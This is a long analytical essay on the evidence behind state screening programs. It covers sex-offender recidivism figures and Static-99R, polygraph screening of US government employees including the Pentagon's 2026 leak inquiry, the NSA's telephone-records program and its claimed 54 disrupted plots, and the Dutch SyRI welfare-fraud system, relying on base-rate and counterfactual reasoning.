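Defenders of the high figures reply that arrests and convictions miss most sexual offences, because many victims never go to the police and many reports lead to no arrest. Recidivism researchers accept that this makes their rates too low. The Congressional Research Service's *Civil Commitment of Sexually Dangerous Persons* mentions studies in which almost all sex offenders eventually reoffend.

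How much this could raise the 8% depends on how many offences each reoffender commits. Suppose, for illustration, that every offence has the same independent chance p of leading to an arrest, and that every reoffender commits k offences in the nine years. Then:

True share who reoffend = share arrested ÷ [1 − (1 − p)^k]

With 8% arrested, the true share would be:

| Chance of arrest per offence | 1 offence each | 2 offences each | 5 offences each | 10 offences each |
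|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | impossible (over 100%) | 82% | 35% | 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 42% | 20% | 12% |
| 20% | 40% | 22% | 12% | 9% |

Undetected offences could explain the whole gap between 8% and 80% only if reoffenders committed one or two offences each in nine years and very few of those offences led to an arrest. That is hard to reconcile with the usual picture of sex offenders as compulsive repeaters, because people who offend often have more chances to be caught. The more often reoffenders offend, the closer the true rate is to 8%. A true rate two to four times the recorded one would be unsurprising, but nobody has measured it.

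Undetected offences are a weaker explanation for the fall in recorded reoffending over time, because they could cause it only if men got better at avoiding arrest each year after release. They also lower the recorded rate for the comparison group of men with other kinds of criminal record. Even if many offences go undetected, Freeman-Longo's assertion is still not based on a measurement.

### Static-99R as an alternative to judging the class

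Alaska had no well-tested checklist when it passed its law in 1994. By the time of *Smith*, assessors had Static-99. The current version, Static-99R, scores ten facts about a man's age, relationship history, criminal record and victims, for a total from −3 to 12. According to Wilson and Prescott (2018), nearly 70% of offenders score 3 or lower, which means average risk or less. Fewer than 5% reach the level of risk that would justify civil commitment, the detention of a dangerous person after a prison sentence ends.

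The Static-99R ranks people moderately well. In a randomly chosen pair of men, one who reoffended and one who didn't, the reoffender has the higher score about two times in three. Guessing would be right half the time. *Testing the Static-99R as a Global Screen for Risk of Sex Crime* (Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues, 2020) found similar accuracy among 858 people released from Norwegian prisons. Of these, 29 (3.4%) committed a new sex offence in about six years.

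The tool's calibration has been worse. In five field studies, its 2016 tables predicted on average 1.88 times as many reoffenders as researchers found. Its developers lowered the expected rates for ordinary samples, and *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021) added guidance on adjusting for offence-free time. Most of the ten facts the tool uses can never improve, a limit that this guidance partly addresses. Letting assessors adjust scores by their own judgment may not help. In an Ontario study that Ellman and Ellman cite, such adjustments made predictions less accurate, mostly by overstating the risk.

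A registry that used the tool to register only high-risk offenders would miss some people who reoffend. In Hanson and colleagues' 2014 data, the high-risk group made up a quarter of offenders and a little over half of those detected reoffending within five years. A legislature might reasonably impose a light duty, such as confirming an address, on all offenders, and apply a ban on living in most of a city only to the high-risk group. Removing people after 10 or 15 offence-free years would be easier to defend, because by then most of them are no riskier than people the state doesn't register.

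### Later rulings and the effect of registries

Some courts have since objected to judging everyone in the class alike. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court struck down automatic 25-year registration for juveniles guilty of serious sex offences, because the law gave them no chance to show they were not high-risk. But the court contrasted the juveniles' reoffending rate of 2–7% with the "high likelihood" for adults. Ellman and Ellman note that the juvenile figure was a five-year rate, and that the rates for low-risk and moderate-risk adults fall in the same range.

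The California Supreme Court was just as inconsistent. In 2015 it held that San Diego County could not apply residency restrictions to every sex offender on parole without considering each person's circumstances. In a companion case, it repeated a ballot measure's claim that sex offenders are "the least likely to be cured" and "the most likely to reoffend", and attributed the claim to a Justice Department report. The words came from a Texas state senator, who introduced them with "I like to say" in a speech at a conference whose proceedings the department had published.

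In *Does v. Snyder* (2016), the federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that Michigan's amended registry law was punishment, so the state could not apply it retroactively. The judges also found little evidence in the record that the law reduced reoffending.

Even a correct reoffending rate would not show whether registration reduces reoffending. Kristen Zgoba and Meghan Mitchell, in a 2021 meta-analysis of 25 years of research, found that registration and notification laws had no significant effect on reoffending. J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff found more mixed effects in *Do Sex Offender Registration and Notification Laws Affect Criminal Behavior?* (2011). Registration with the police appeared to reduce sex offences, mainly against victims the offender knew. Publishing the registry appeared to deter people who were not on it but to increase reoffending by those who were, perhaps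 because losing jobs, housing and friends left them with less to lose. If so, a police-only registry is less intrusive than a public one and better at preventing registrants from reoffending.

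## Polygraph screening of government employees

Unlike sex-offender registries, which apply to convicted people, polygraph screening applies to employees whom nobody suspects, in the hope of finding the few who are spies. The Department of Energy, which manages the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening its staff in 1999. Four years later, a scientific review that the department had commissioned found the test too inaccurate for this purpose.

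### How a chart becomes a verdict

A polygraph records a person's breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while they answer yes-or-no questions. The relevant questions are about the conduct the examiner is looking for, and the others serve as a comparison. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* explains that examiners take a stronger reaction to the relevant questions as a sign of deception. The examiner or a computer program combines the differences in reaction into a score, and a person whose score crosses a threshold "fails".

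The polygraph measures physical agitation, which has many causes besides lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) points out that a truthful person may fear a wrong verdict or simply be nervous about the test. It cites evidence that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or whom others believe to be guilty, can react much as liars are supposed to.

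The National Research Council, which carries out studies for the US National Academy of Sciences, based its estimates of polygraph accuracy on 57 studies. All of them tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes in which the researchers knew who was lying. The Council concluded that such tests can tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" among people not trained to defeat them.

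Even that probably overstated the polygraph's accuracy in ordinary practice. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. In studies of real investigations, examiners often knew the evidence before they judged the charts, and the test result could affect what researchers later counted as the truth. For example, a guilty suspect who fails may confess under questioning, and the study then counts the test as correct. But investigators may stop questioning a guilty suspect who passes, in which case the error is never discovered.

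### From a known incident to a general question

An investigator looking into a missing file can ask, "Did you take the file home yesterday?", and both people know what a truthful answer would be. A screening examiner has no incident to ask about and must use a broader question, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An engineer who once complained to her husband about a delayed project may not know whether that counts. A colleague who did the same thing may not think about it at all, so their polygraph charts could look quite different.

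The examiner usually cannot find out afterwards whether a "no" was true, which makes the accuracy of screening hard to measure. The National Research Council found that federal agencies did not collect their results in a form that would allow this measurement. The agencies also did not agree on whether the test was meant to catch major security violations or to prompt admissions, however minor.

Screening job applicants also requires inferring future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. An applicant who lies about past drug use may be more likely to sell secrets later, but the Council found neither an explicit theory linking the two nor evidence for one.

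The American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association cited 80 research projects with accuracy rates from 80% to 98%. It admitted that most of them concerned specific incidents, but argued that screening records the same bodily reactions and so should be about as accurate. But screening questions are more ambiguous, so reactions to them are harder to interpret even if the recordings are equally good.

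### The espionage scare and Congress

In 1998, intelligence reports suggested that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the Energy Department's laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American who worked at Los Alamos. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. They indicted him on 59 counts of mishandling classified information, and he pleaded guilty to one.

President Clinton had ordered the Department of Energy to overhaul its counterintelligence and to consider polygraph screening. In March 1999 the department began testing about 800 employees in high-risk programs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department proposed in August to cover 3,000 people, and that autumn Congress made screening compulsory and extended it to 13,000. In December, after protests from laboratory staff, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said 800 would be enough,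 but the next year Congress added employees with access to certain intelligence material. By 2003 the program could have covered more than 20,000 people.

The department had said screening would deter leaks and give early warning of them, speed up interim security clearances, and let employees under suspicion clear their names quickly. None of these reasons included an estimate of how many spies the test would find or how many loyal employees it would flag. In 2001 Congress told the department to design a new program that took account of the National Research Council's review, which was then under way.

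### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The review supplied the missing estimate for a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 people, including 10 spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning that in a randomly chosen pair of one liar and one truthful person, the liar would have the more suspicious score nine times in ten. The National Research Council thought real screening could not reach 0.90, so an agency should expect worse results than those below.

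An agency still has to choose a threshold. The Council called one that catches most spies "suspicious" and one that spares most innocent people "friendly". It gave these expected results for the same test at two settings:

| Threshold and result | Spies | Other employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious: fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| Suspicious: pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Friendly: fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
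| Friendly: pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |

At the suspicious threshold, the polygraph detects 80% of guilty people and wrongly flags 16% of innocent people. Of the 1,606 people who fail, 1,598 are innocent and 8 are guilty, so the positive predictive value is 0.5%.

The counts come from a simple model in which the scores of liars and of truthful people each form a bell curve, with the same spread but different centres. An accuracy index of 0.90 puts the centres about 1.81 standard deviations apart. To catch 80% of the liars, the agency must set the threshold 0.84 standard deviations below the liars' centre, or 0.97 above the truthful people's centre. About 17% of truthful people score above that threshold, close to the 16% in the table. For the friendly setting, the agency moves the threshold to 0.84 standard deviations above the liars' centre. Then only 0.4% of truthful people fail, but the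 test catches only 20% of the liars.

To describe this trade-off, the Council used a false positive index, the number of innocent people who fail for each deceptive person the test correctly identifies:

False positive index = [false positive rate × (1 − base rate)] ÷ (sensitivity × base rate)

The index is 1,598 ÷ 8, or about 200, at the suspicious threshold and 39 ÷ 2, or about 20, at the friendly one.

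If police gave the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, about 4,000 guilty and 800 innocent suspects would fail at the suspicious threshold. The index would be 0.2, and 83% of those who failed would be guilty. The machine and threshold are the same as for the employees, but the base rate is different. The last part of the formula, (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate, is 1 when the base rate is 1 in 2 and 999 when it is 1 in 1,000, so the index is about a thousand times higher among the employees. A detective may be right that the polygraph works well on suspects, but that is no reason to recommend it for screening. The same arithmetic applies to any search for a rare property in a large population, including scanning AI users' conversations.

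The figure of ten spies is an assumption, since nobody knows the real number. The National Research Council noted that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. If the true rate were ten times that, or 1 in 10,000, the index at the suspicious threshold would be about 2,000. But disclosing classified information to someone, including in what the Council called "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage. An agency therefore needs to decide which offence it is screening for before it can interpret a failed test.

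If each follow-up took one investigator two weeks, checking all 1,606 people who failed would take about 64 years of work. That might be worthwhile to catch eight spies in the nuclear laboratories, provided the investigators could recognize them. Doctors accept poor screening tests on similar grounds, but they usually have a more accurate second test for people who screen positive. No such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. The spies' charts would look the same as those of the 1,598 loyal employees who failed, so investigators would have to work through each person's bank records, travel and contacts. Meanwhile, the agency would have to leave the loyal employees under suspicion or take them off sensitive work. Some would resign, and other scientists might never apply.

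The Energy Department, the Defense Department and the FBI reported very few failed tests, so they seemed to have avoided this problem by using friendly thresholds. A program with a friendly threshold must miss most of the deceptive people it examines. In the example, the friendly threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies.

The Council concluded that the test's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening". If agencies used it anyway, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

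### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening reply that it could be useful even if the charts were meaningless. An employee who believes the machine works may decide not to sell secrets, a spy may decide not to apply for the job, and a nervous examinee may admit to something the agency would never have discovered.

Some agencies seem to have valued polygraph examinations mainly for the admissions they prompted. In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, reported that officials deciding on clearances at the National Security Agency cared more about what people admitted during the examination than about the test results. In 2000 the Redmond Panel, a group of experts convened by the House intelligence committee, called the polygraph an essential part of counterintelligence while acknowledging that it was not scientifically precise.

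The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some value in prompting admissions and deterring misconduct. It found many anecdotes about admissions, and indirect evidence that people behave differently when they expect a test to expose them and expect to face consequences. It found no direct scientific evidence of the size of either effect. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily to an examiner with a working polygraph than to an interrogator with a fake one they believe is real. Even if the admissions are real, the polygraph's measurements may contribute nothing to them.

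An agency could test what the polygraph adds by randomly assigning employees to interviews of equal length with or without one, then counting the serious admissions in each group that investigators later confirm. If the interviews without a polygraph produced as many, the polygraph would fail the third step of proportionality, because a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim. Deterrence is harder to measure because nobody can count the people who decided not to spy.

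The defence also depends on secrecy about the test's weaknesses. A spy who knew that his agency used the friendly threshold in the example would expect to pass four times out of five. The National Research Council observed that deterrence is stronger when employees are unsure where the threshold lies, and would fade if they learned that nobody ever failed. An agency that relies on deterrence therefore has a motive to withhold the honest accuracy figures that outsiders would need to judge the program.

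Officials may also come to trust the polygraph, and managers who trust a passed test may relax other precautions. The Council gave this risk more weight than any deterrent benefit. The most serious spies also have the strongest reasons to learn how to defeat the test. Deterrence is a reasonable argument for occasional testing in a few sensitive posts, but a weak one for testing 20,000 people, because testing more people produces more false alarms and nobody has shown that it increases deterrence.

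### What the Energy Department changed

In April 2003 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham initially proposed to keep the existing program largely unchanged, arguing that the department already used failed tests only to prompt further investigation. Senators from both parties objected. Jeff Bingaman warned of a false sense of confidence, and Pete Domenici called the system an affront.

By September the department's deputy secretary, Kyle McSlarrow, recommended compulsory tests for about 4,500 people. The final rule of October 2006 barred screening without a "specific cause", and the department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. The rule also required video and audio recordings of every examination. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy prohibited denying anyone access to information or programs solely because of a polygraph result.

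"Specific cause" was a broad term, however. It covered signs of unreported foreign contacts and inquiries into particular incidents, where there is some reason to think the base rate is higher. It also covered random selection and assignments for which another agency demanded a test. Neither is evidence about the employee, so a failed test in those cases would be no more informative than before. The rule mainly cut the number of people exposed to a false alarm, by roughly nine-tenths.

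A 2006 report by the National Science Foundation and the White House science office also found little theory to explain how bodily reactions relate to deception. It did credit the polygraph with value as a deterrent, and it asked for data on actual security breaches, which researchers would need to test any new method. The Pentagon nevertheless expanded its counterintelligence screening in 2008 and planned to give troops in Afghanistan hand-held lie detectors. Stephen Fienberg, who had headed the National Research Council's study, called that plan "a mockery of what we advocated".

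### The Pentagon's leak inquiries of 2025–26

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth began a campaign against leaks to the press in March 2025. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media*, the campaign included extensive polygraph testing, limits on reporters' access, and a joint task force with the Justice Department.

In the summer of 2026, news organizations reported that the war with Iran had left the United States short of missiles and interceptors. Investigators responded by giving polygraph tests to about 50 members of the Joint Staff, the military's central planning body. *Pentagon subjects 50 members of the joint staff to polygraph tests* (Swan, Entous and Haberman) reported that investigators asked whether people had disclosed classified information to the press and whether they had provided information about munitions stocks.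 The Hindustan Times' *Lie detectors, 50 officials and a leak hunt* reported that the tests took place in August and relayed that people familiar with the effort thought it was partly meant to deter others.

This inquiry fell between a criminal investigation and general screening. A leak had evidently occurred, and the question about munitions was fairly specific, but the question about disclosing classified information to the press was much closer to a screening question. The base rate of leakers among the 50 depended on how investigators chose them from a staff of 1,500 to 2,000. It would be higher than in the staff as a whole if they picked people who had seen the leaked figures, but might not be if they picked people for their rank.

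Suppose the test performed as well as in the 10,000-employee example, at the suspicious threshold:

| Leakers among the 50 | Leakers expected to fail | Innocent people expected to fail | Chance that someone who fails is a leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 7.8 | 9% |
| 5 | 4 | 7.2 | 36% |
| 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 56% |

These odds are much better than 0.5%, but with a single leaker, more than nine in ten of those who failed would be innocent. If the leaker worked elsewhere, about eight innocent people would still fail.

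In late October Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the Joint Staff's director of strategy, plans and policy. A Pentagon official told reporters that Sylvia had failed three polygraphs and had leaked classified information. CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* reported that the official gave no evidence, and that two other Pentagon sources disputed that he had leaked classified information. Hegseth had already dismissed three aides as suspected leakers in 2025, and prosecutors charged none of them.

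According to an internal Pentagon report described in *Fired general admitted to leaking classified Iran and Ukraine info, report says* (Caputo and Novelly, 2026), Sylvia failed four polygraph tests and then admitted on video to giving reporters classified information. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, had reported that he denied sharing anything classified.

Four failed tests are probably weaker evidence than they seem, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. If each test carried an independent 16% risk of a false alarm, an innocent person would fail all four only about once in 1,500 times. But a truthful person who reacts strongly to being under suspicion will probably react that way each time, and perhaps more strongly after the first failure. The alleged admissions are potentially much better evidence, since investigators can compare them with notes, messages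 and meetings. Sylvia might also have made any admissions without the polygraph, as the report described him as cooperative and said that he had handed over his phone.

The admissions also went beyond the munitions stories. Caputo (2026) reported in *Fired general accused of being source for Wall Street Journal, NYT* that they included one conversation about Hegseth's dismissals of military leaders. Sources described that conversation as a possible breach of military conduct rules. A separate legal analysis alleged that Sylvia had discussed munitions stockpiles. An agency can therefore count an examination prompted by one leak as a success even if the resulting admission is about something else.

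By mid-November the military was preparing charges against Sylvia but had not filed any. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* cited a Washington Post report of doubts that prosecutors could prove a case. People familiar with the matter said Sylvia might have kept his remarks general enough to avoid disclosing classified information, as senior officers routinely do.

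## The NSA's telephone records and the count of 54 plots

Defenders of the polygraph relied mostly on anecdotes about admissions. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government, but it also collected Americans' telephone records. Officials defended that collection with a count, saying that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist events. Within four months, the number of those cases that depended on telephone records had shrunk to roughly one.

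### What the NSA collected

The program began in secret after the attacks of 11 September 2001, on the president's authority. From May 2006 it ran under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears the government's surveillance applications in closed session. The orders relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Every day, certain telephone companies sent the NSA nearly all their calling records. Each record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what was said. The NSA kept the records for five years. The Guardian revealed the program in June 2013, using documents that the NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked.

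Analysts had to begin each search with a "seed", usually a telephone number. One of 22 designated officials first had to find reasonable suspicion, based on stated facts, that the seed was associated with a terrorist group. The software then displayed every number in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. The NSA called each step a "hop".

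The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, or PCLOB, is an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. To show how far a search could reach, PCLOB (2014) assumed that each number leads to 75 new ones, so that the last of h hops adds 75^h numbers. The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. If none of their networks overlapped, the reach would be:

| Hop | Numbers added, one seed | Numbers added, 300 seeds |
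|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 22,500 |
| 2 | 5,625 | 1.7 million |
| 3 | 421,875 | 127 million |

In real networks, friends share friends, which lowers the total, and NSA technicians lowered it further by removing some numbers with very many callers. The total also depends heavily on the assumed 75 new contacts per number. With 40, three hops from one seed would add 64,000 numbers, and with 150 they would add 3.4 million. In each case, the third hop accounts for nearly all the numbers. A person could come within three hops of a suspect by calling the same dentist as the suspect's cousin.

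From 2012 the NSA's computers could run these searches automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without needing any suspicion about the number they typed in. The suspicion requirement therefore protected people outside the three hops much better than people inside them. If five of the numbers within two hops of a seed belonged to accomplices, they would make up less than one in a thousand of the numbers there.

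### From 54 events to one case

In June 2013 General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told Congress that the leaked programs had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. He soon gave the number as 54, describing 42 as disrupted plots and 12 as cases of material support, such as sending money to a terrorist group. Only 13 of the 54 had a connection to the United States.

The list also included events from a second program, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which the NSA obtains the communications of foreigners abroad, including their content, with the compelled help of American companies. PCLOB reports that the intelligence agencies had listed events in which either program "contributed to a success story". Section 215 had contributed to 12 of the 54 (not the same 12 as the material-support cases), so the other 42 were no evidence for keeping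 the telephone records.

That summer and autumn, senators on the Judiciary Committee questioned the claim. In July John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, told them that one case came close to being one the government would have missed without the telephone records. The case involved Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to a Somali militant group. In October Alexander agreed with the committee's chairman, Patrick Leahy, that the 54 were not all plots and that only 13 had a link to the United States.

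The count could reach 54 without any invented cases because "contributed" is a very low threshold. An agency meets it by passing on a telephone number that the FBI already has. But an audience that hears "54" in a debate about Americans' telephone records will probably assume that the records stopped 54 attacks.

### The Board's review of the 12 cases

PCLOB examined each of the 12 cases to which Section 215 had contributed. In *Statement of David Medine*, his testimony to a House committee as the Board's chairman, Medine (2014) said that the Board received classified briefings and documents, a demonstration at the NSA and the full cooperation of the intelligence agencies. The Board sent the agencies its draft account of the program's effectiveness so that they could correct the facts, but withheld its conclusions. This was sensible because the agencies knew the cases best and also had the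 most to gain from a favorable finding.

The Board sorted the cases by the kind of help the telephone records had given. One case could belong to several categories:

| What the records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
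| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to disrupting a plot | 0 |

Officials had often cited the 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway. According to PCLOB, the NSA discovered it by intercepting emails in which someone asked an al-Qaeda courier how to mix explosives. The FBI used a national security letter, a demand for records that requires no judge's approval, to identify the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents followed him to New York, where he learned that they were watching him and gave up the plan. The telephone database supplied a new number for one accomplice, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew who he was and how he was connected to Zazi. The FBI did not arrest Medunjanin until January 2010, so getting the number quickly apparently made no difference.

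In two other well-known cases, the database produced phone numbers that the FBI also obtained by other means. One was an early-stage plot against the New York Stock Exchange, and the other was the investigation of David Headley, who helped organize the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

The Moalin case was the strongest of the 12. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between a Somali number it was tracking and a number in San Diego. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated some years earlier and dropped for lack of information. The tip led the FBI to reopen the case, and a court convicted him and three others in 2013. But the number had already come up in other FBI inquiries, and the Board thought agents might well have noticed it without the NSA. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 2020. It added that the classified evidence did not support officials' public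 statements to the extent that they had suggested a larger role for the telephone records.

PCLOB concluded that the program had never made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Three of its five members considered the program unlawful and recommended ending it.

### What would have been missed

The Board was applying a counterfactual test. For each success, a reviewer asks what investigators would have learned, and when, if they had had every tool except this one. The program earns credit only for the difference:

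Effect of the program = harm prevented with it − harm prevented by the other tools alone

A list of the program's contributions doesn't show how likely ordinary methods were to find the same information in time. Suppose that chance was 95% in each of 12 cases. The program would then be expected to have made a difference in 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 cases, even though an official could truthfully report 12 contributions.

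Bulk collection has to be compared with the other tools investigators actually had for getting telephone records, which were subpoenas, court orders and national security letters. These could take days or longer and normally revealed only a suspect's direct contacts. Companies were also required to keep records for only 18 months. Bulk collection was therefore faster, went further back and showed more of the network. The Board looked for a result that depended on any of these advantages and found none.

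Officials also argued that the government might have prevented the September 11 attacks if the NSA had had a database of American calls. In early 2000 Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, telephoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was listening to the calls but did not have the caller's number. Officials said the database would have shown the agency that he was in the United States.

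PCLOB replied that the main failure was in sharing information, since the CIA knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa and did not tell the FBI. The government also knew the safe house's number, so it could have asked American telephone companies for records of any calls to or from it. That request would have revealed the same link without a database of everyone's calls. It is less certain that anybody would have thought to make it in 2000. Alternative methods usually look more obvious in hindsight, which tends to make a program seem less useful than it was.

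### The dissenting members and the value of a negative result

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented from the recommendation to end the program. Brand argued that a preventive program should not have to show that it had already stopped an attack. She saw its main benefit as immediate access to the records in a crisis, and said its full value might not be clear until the next large plot. She thought the intrusion was small, because the records carried no names and analysts never looked at the overwhelming majority of them.

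Brand was right that seven years without a major success proves little about rare events. If the program prevented one large attack every 25 years on average, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be e^(−7/25), or about 76%. For the same reason, the record didn't support her argument. To value the program as insurance, she needed to estimate how often such plots occur and how likely the records are to expose them. The Board had some evidence on how likely the records are to expose plots. The program had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the attempted Times Square bombing of 2010. A program that detected half of all such plots would have a one-in-eight chance of missing all three.

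The members also disagreed about who bore the burden of proof. Medine cited the 9/11 Commission's principle that the executive must show that a power "actually materially enhances security". Brand would have kept the program until the government had an adequate alternative. With so little evidence either way, the answer depends almost entirely on who has to prove their case. The Commission's rule seems better for a program that covers almost everyone, because the government holds any evidence that the program works and can produce it.

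Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy, but she wanted to modify it and disagreed with the majority's analysis of its effectiveness. All five members favored dropping the third hop and keeping the records for less time, and Brand believed these changes would not reduce the program's operational value. If each number has 75 new contacts, as the Board assumed, dropping the third hop removes almost 99% of the numbers a search reaches.

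The five cases in which the records indicated no American link deserve a little more credit than the majority gave them, because an agency that can rule out accomplices at home after an attack abroad can send its agents elsewhere. The majority questioned whether the public should accept the collection of everybody's records for cases that involved no threat to the country.

A negative result is also only as reliable as the database is complete. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign plotter has an American contact, and that the records would reveal a real contact six times in ten. If a search finds nothing, the chance of a contact falls to:

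(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ [(0.10 × 0.40) + 0.90] = 4.3%

That is useful, but it doesn't rule out a link. A plotter who communicates by email, as Zazi did, may leave no trace in telephone records. The government could have answered much of the same question, though more slowly, by asking the companies about the foreign number.

### The successor program

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which ended bulk collection. Except in emergencies, the NSA now needed a court order for a particular number or device. It could then obtain records up to two hops from that number or device. PCLOB's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020) found this version constitutional and authorized by law, and found no abuse.

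In 2018 the NSA still received 434 million records, some of them duplicates, under only 14 court orders. The records involved 19 million telephone numbers, or about 1.4 million per order. In the Board's earlier example, two hops would add 5,625 numbers. One order could cover several numbers or devices, and a business may have thousands of callers, which would explain some of the difference.

Over four years the records contributed to only 15 intelligence reports, including some on the 2016 Pulse nightclub shooting in Florida. Two of the 15 gave the FBI new information. After one of them, the FBI vetted a person and decided that no further action was needed. The other concerned a telephone number already known to the authorities and led the FBI to open a foreign intelligence investigation. The New York Times put the program's cost at $100 million, or $50 million for each report with new information.

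"Unique information" is a much better measure than "contributed", because it excludes what the FBI had learned by other means. But information can be unique without preventing harm, as in the case of the person the FBI vetted and dropped.

Another published statistic was misleading in a different way. The NSA estimated that its analysts had used 22,360 search terms associated with Americans to query the records in 2016 and 164,682 in 2018. Analysts used one tool to search several databases at once, and each term counted as a query of the telephone records even if it was an email address, which could never match one. The increase therefore doesn't show that the program was becoming more useful or more intrusive. The number of court orders fell sharply over the same period.

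The records themselves were unreliable. One company's system entered wrong numbers for the people receiving calls, and the NSA's software then automatically requested the contacts of those numbers. The NSA could check that a date field contained a date, but not that the call had taken place. Four applications to the surveillance court relied on inaccurate records from a company. By May 2018 neither the companies nor the NSA could identify all the bad records, so the NSA deleted everything it had collected except records used in intelligence reports. It suspended the program in early 2019, citing the program's intelligence value, its costs and these data problems.

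### David Anderson's review of British bulk powers

A British review was more favorable to bulk collection. In 2016 the government asked David Anderson, then the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the operational case for four powers in a bill before Parliament. His team had security clearance, studied about 60 cases and considered whether other methods could have achieved the same results. Anderson found the case proven for intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records about communications in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He thought the case for the fourth power, hacking equipment in bulk, was promising but not yet proven.

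Britain's closest equivalent of the Section 215 program was its bulk acquisition of communications records. The British agencies kept these records for 12 months, compared with the NSA's five years, and used them far more. MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use such data in 2015, while the NSA searched from about 300 seeds in 2012. The two counts measure different units, and heavy use doesn't prove success, so the case studies are more important evidence. Most of their details remain secret, so outsiders have to trust Anderson's judgment of them, much as they have to trust the Board's.

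The two reviews are compatible, since they examined different programs in countries with different alternatives. Anderson also left it to Parliament to decide whether the powers were proportionate. The Board's July 2014 report on Section 702 is further evidence that this kind of review can favor an agency. The Board found that program valuable and credited it with providing the first lead in about 30 cases.

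### Section 702 and the Board since 2024

In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years, so its renewal became an issue again in 2026. In recent debates officials have often defended it by saying that roughly 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing draw on it. This figure measures how much the government uses the program, but a case-by-case review would still be needed to determine how many of those items other sources could have supplied.

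In January 2025 the White House removed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Until new appointments restore the quorum, the Board cannot adopt another report like the one on the 12 cases.

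## Welfare-fraud scoring in the Netherlands

SyRI, a Dutch government system, linked official databases to flag people for welfare-fraud investigation. The government kept its risk model secret even from the court that had to rule on the system, whereas reviewers of the NSA's telephone program could check that agency's claims against classified case files. Amsterdam later gave journalists the code and test results for its own model, Smart Check, but the city still could not establish that the model was fair.

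### How SyRI worked

SyRI is short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication". According to The Hague District Court (2020), Dutch agencies were linking files to find fraud years before SyRI received its own legal basis in 2014. In a project that began in 2005, they checked the living arrangements of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities against water companies' consumption figures.

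Under the 2014 law, two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, could ask the Minister of Social Affairs to run a SyRI project, usually covering one neighbourhood. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing, debts, pensions, benefits, education and past fines. The Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, said it was hard to think of any personal data the list left out.

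A project then went through four steps:

1. A data-processing agency combined the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes.
2. Its computers gave points for each risk indicator that applied. A total above a preset cutoff made a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits and sent them to analysts at the ministry's inspectorate.
4. The analysts set aside hits with an innocent explanation, and the minister issued a "risk report" on the rest.

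A risk report was not proof of fraud, and no agency could impose a penalty based on one alone. But the report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person it was about.

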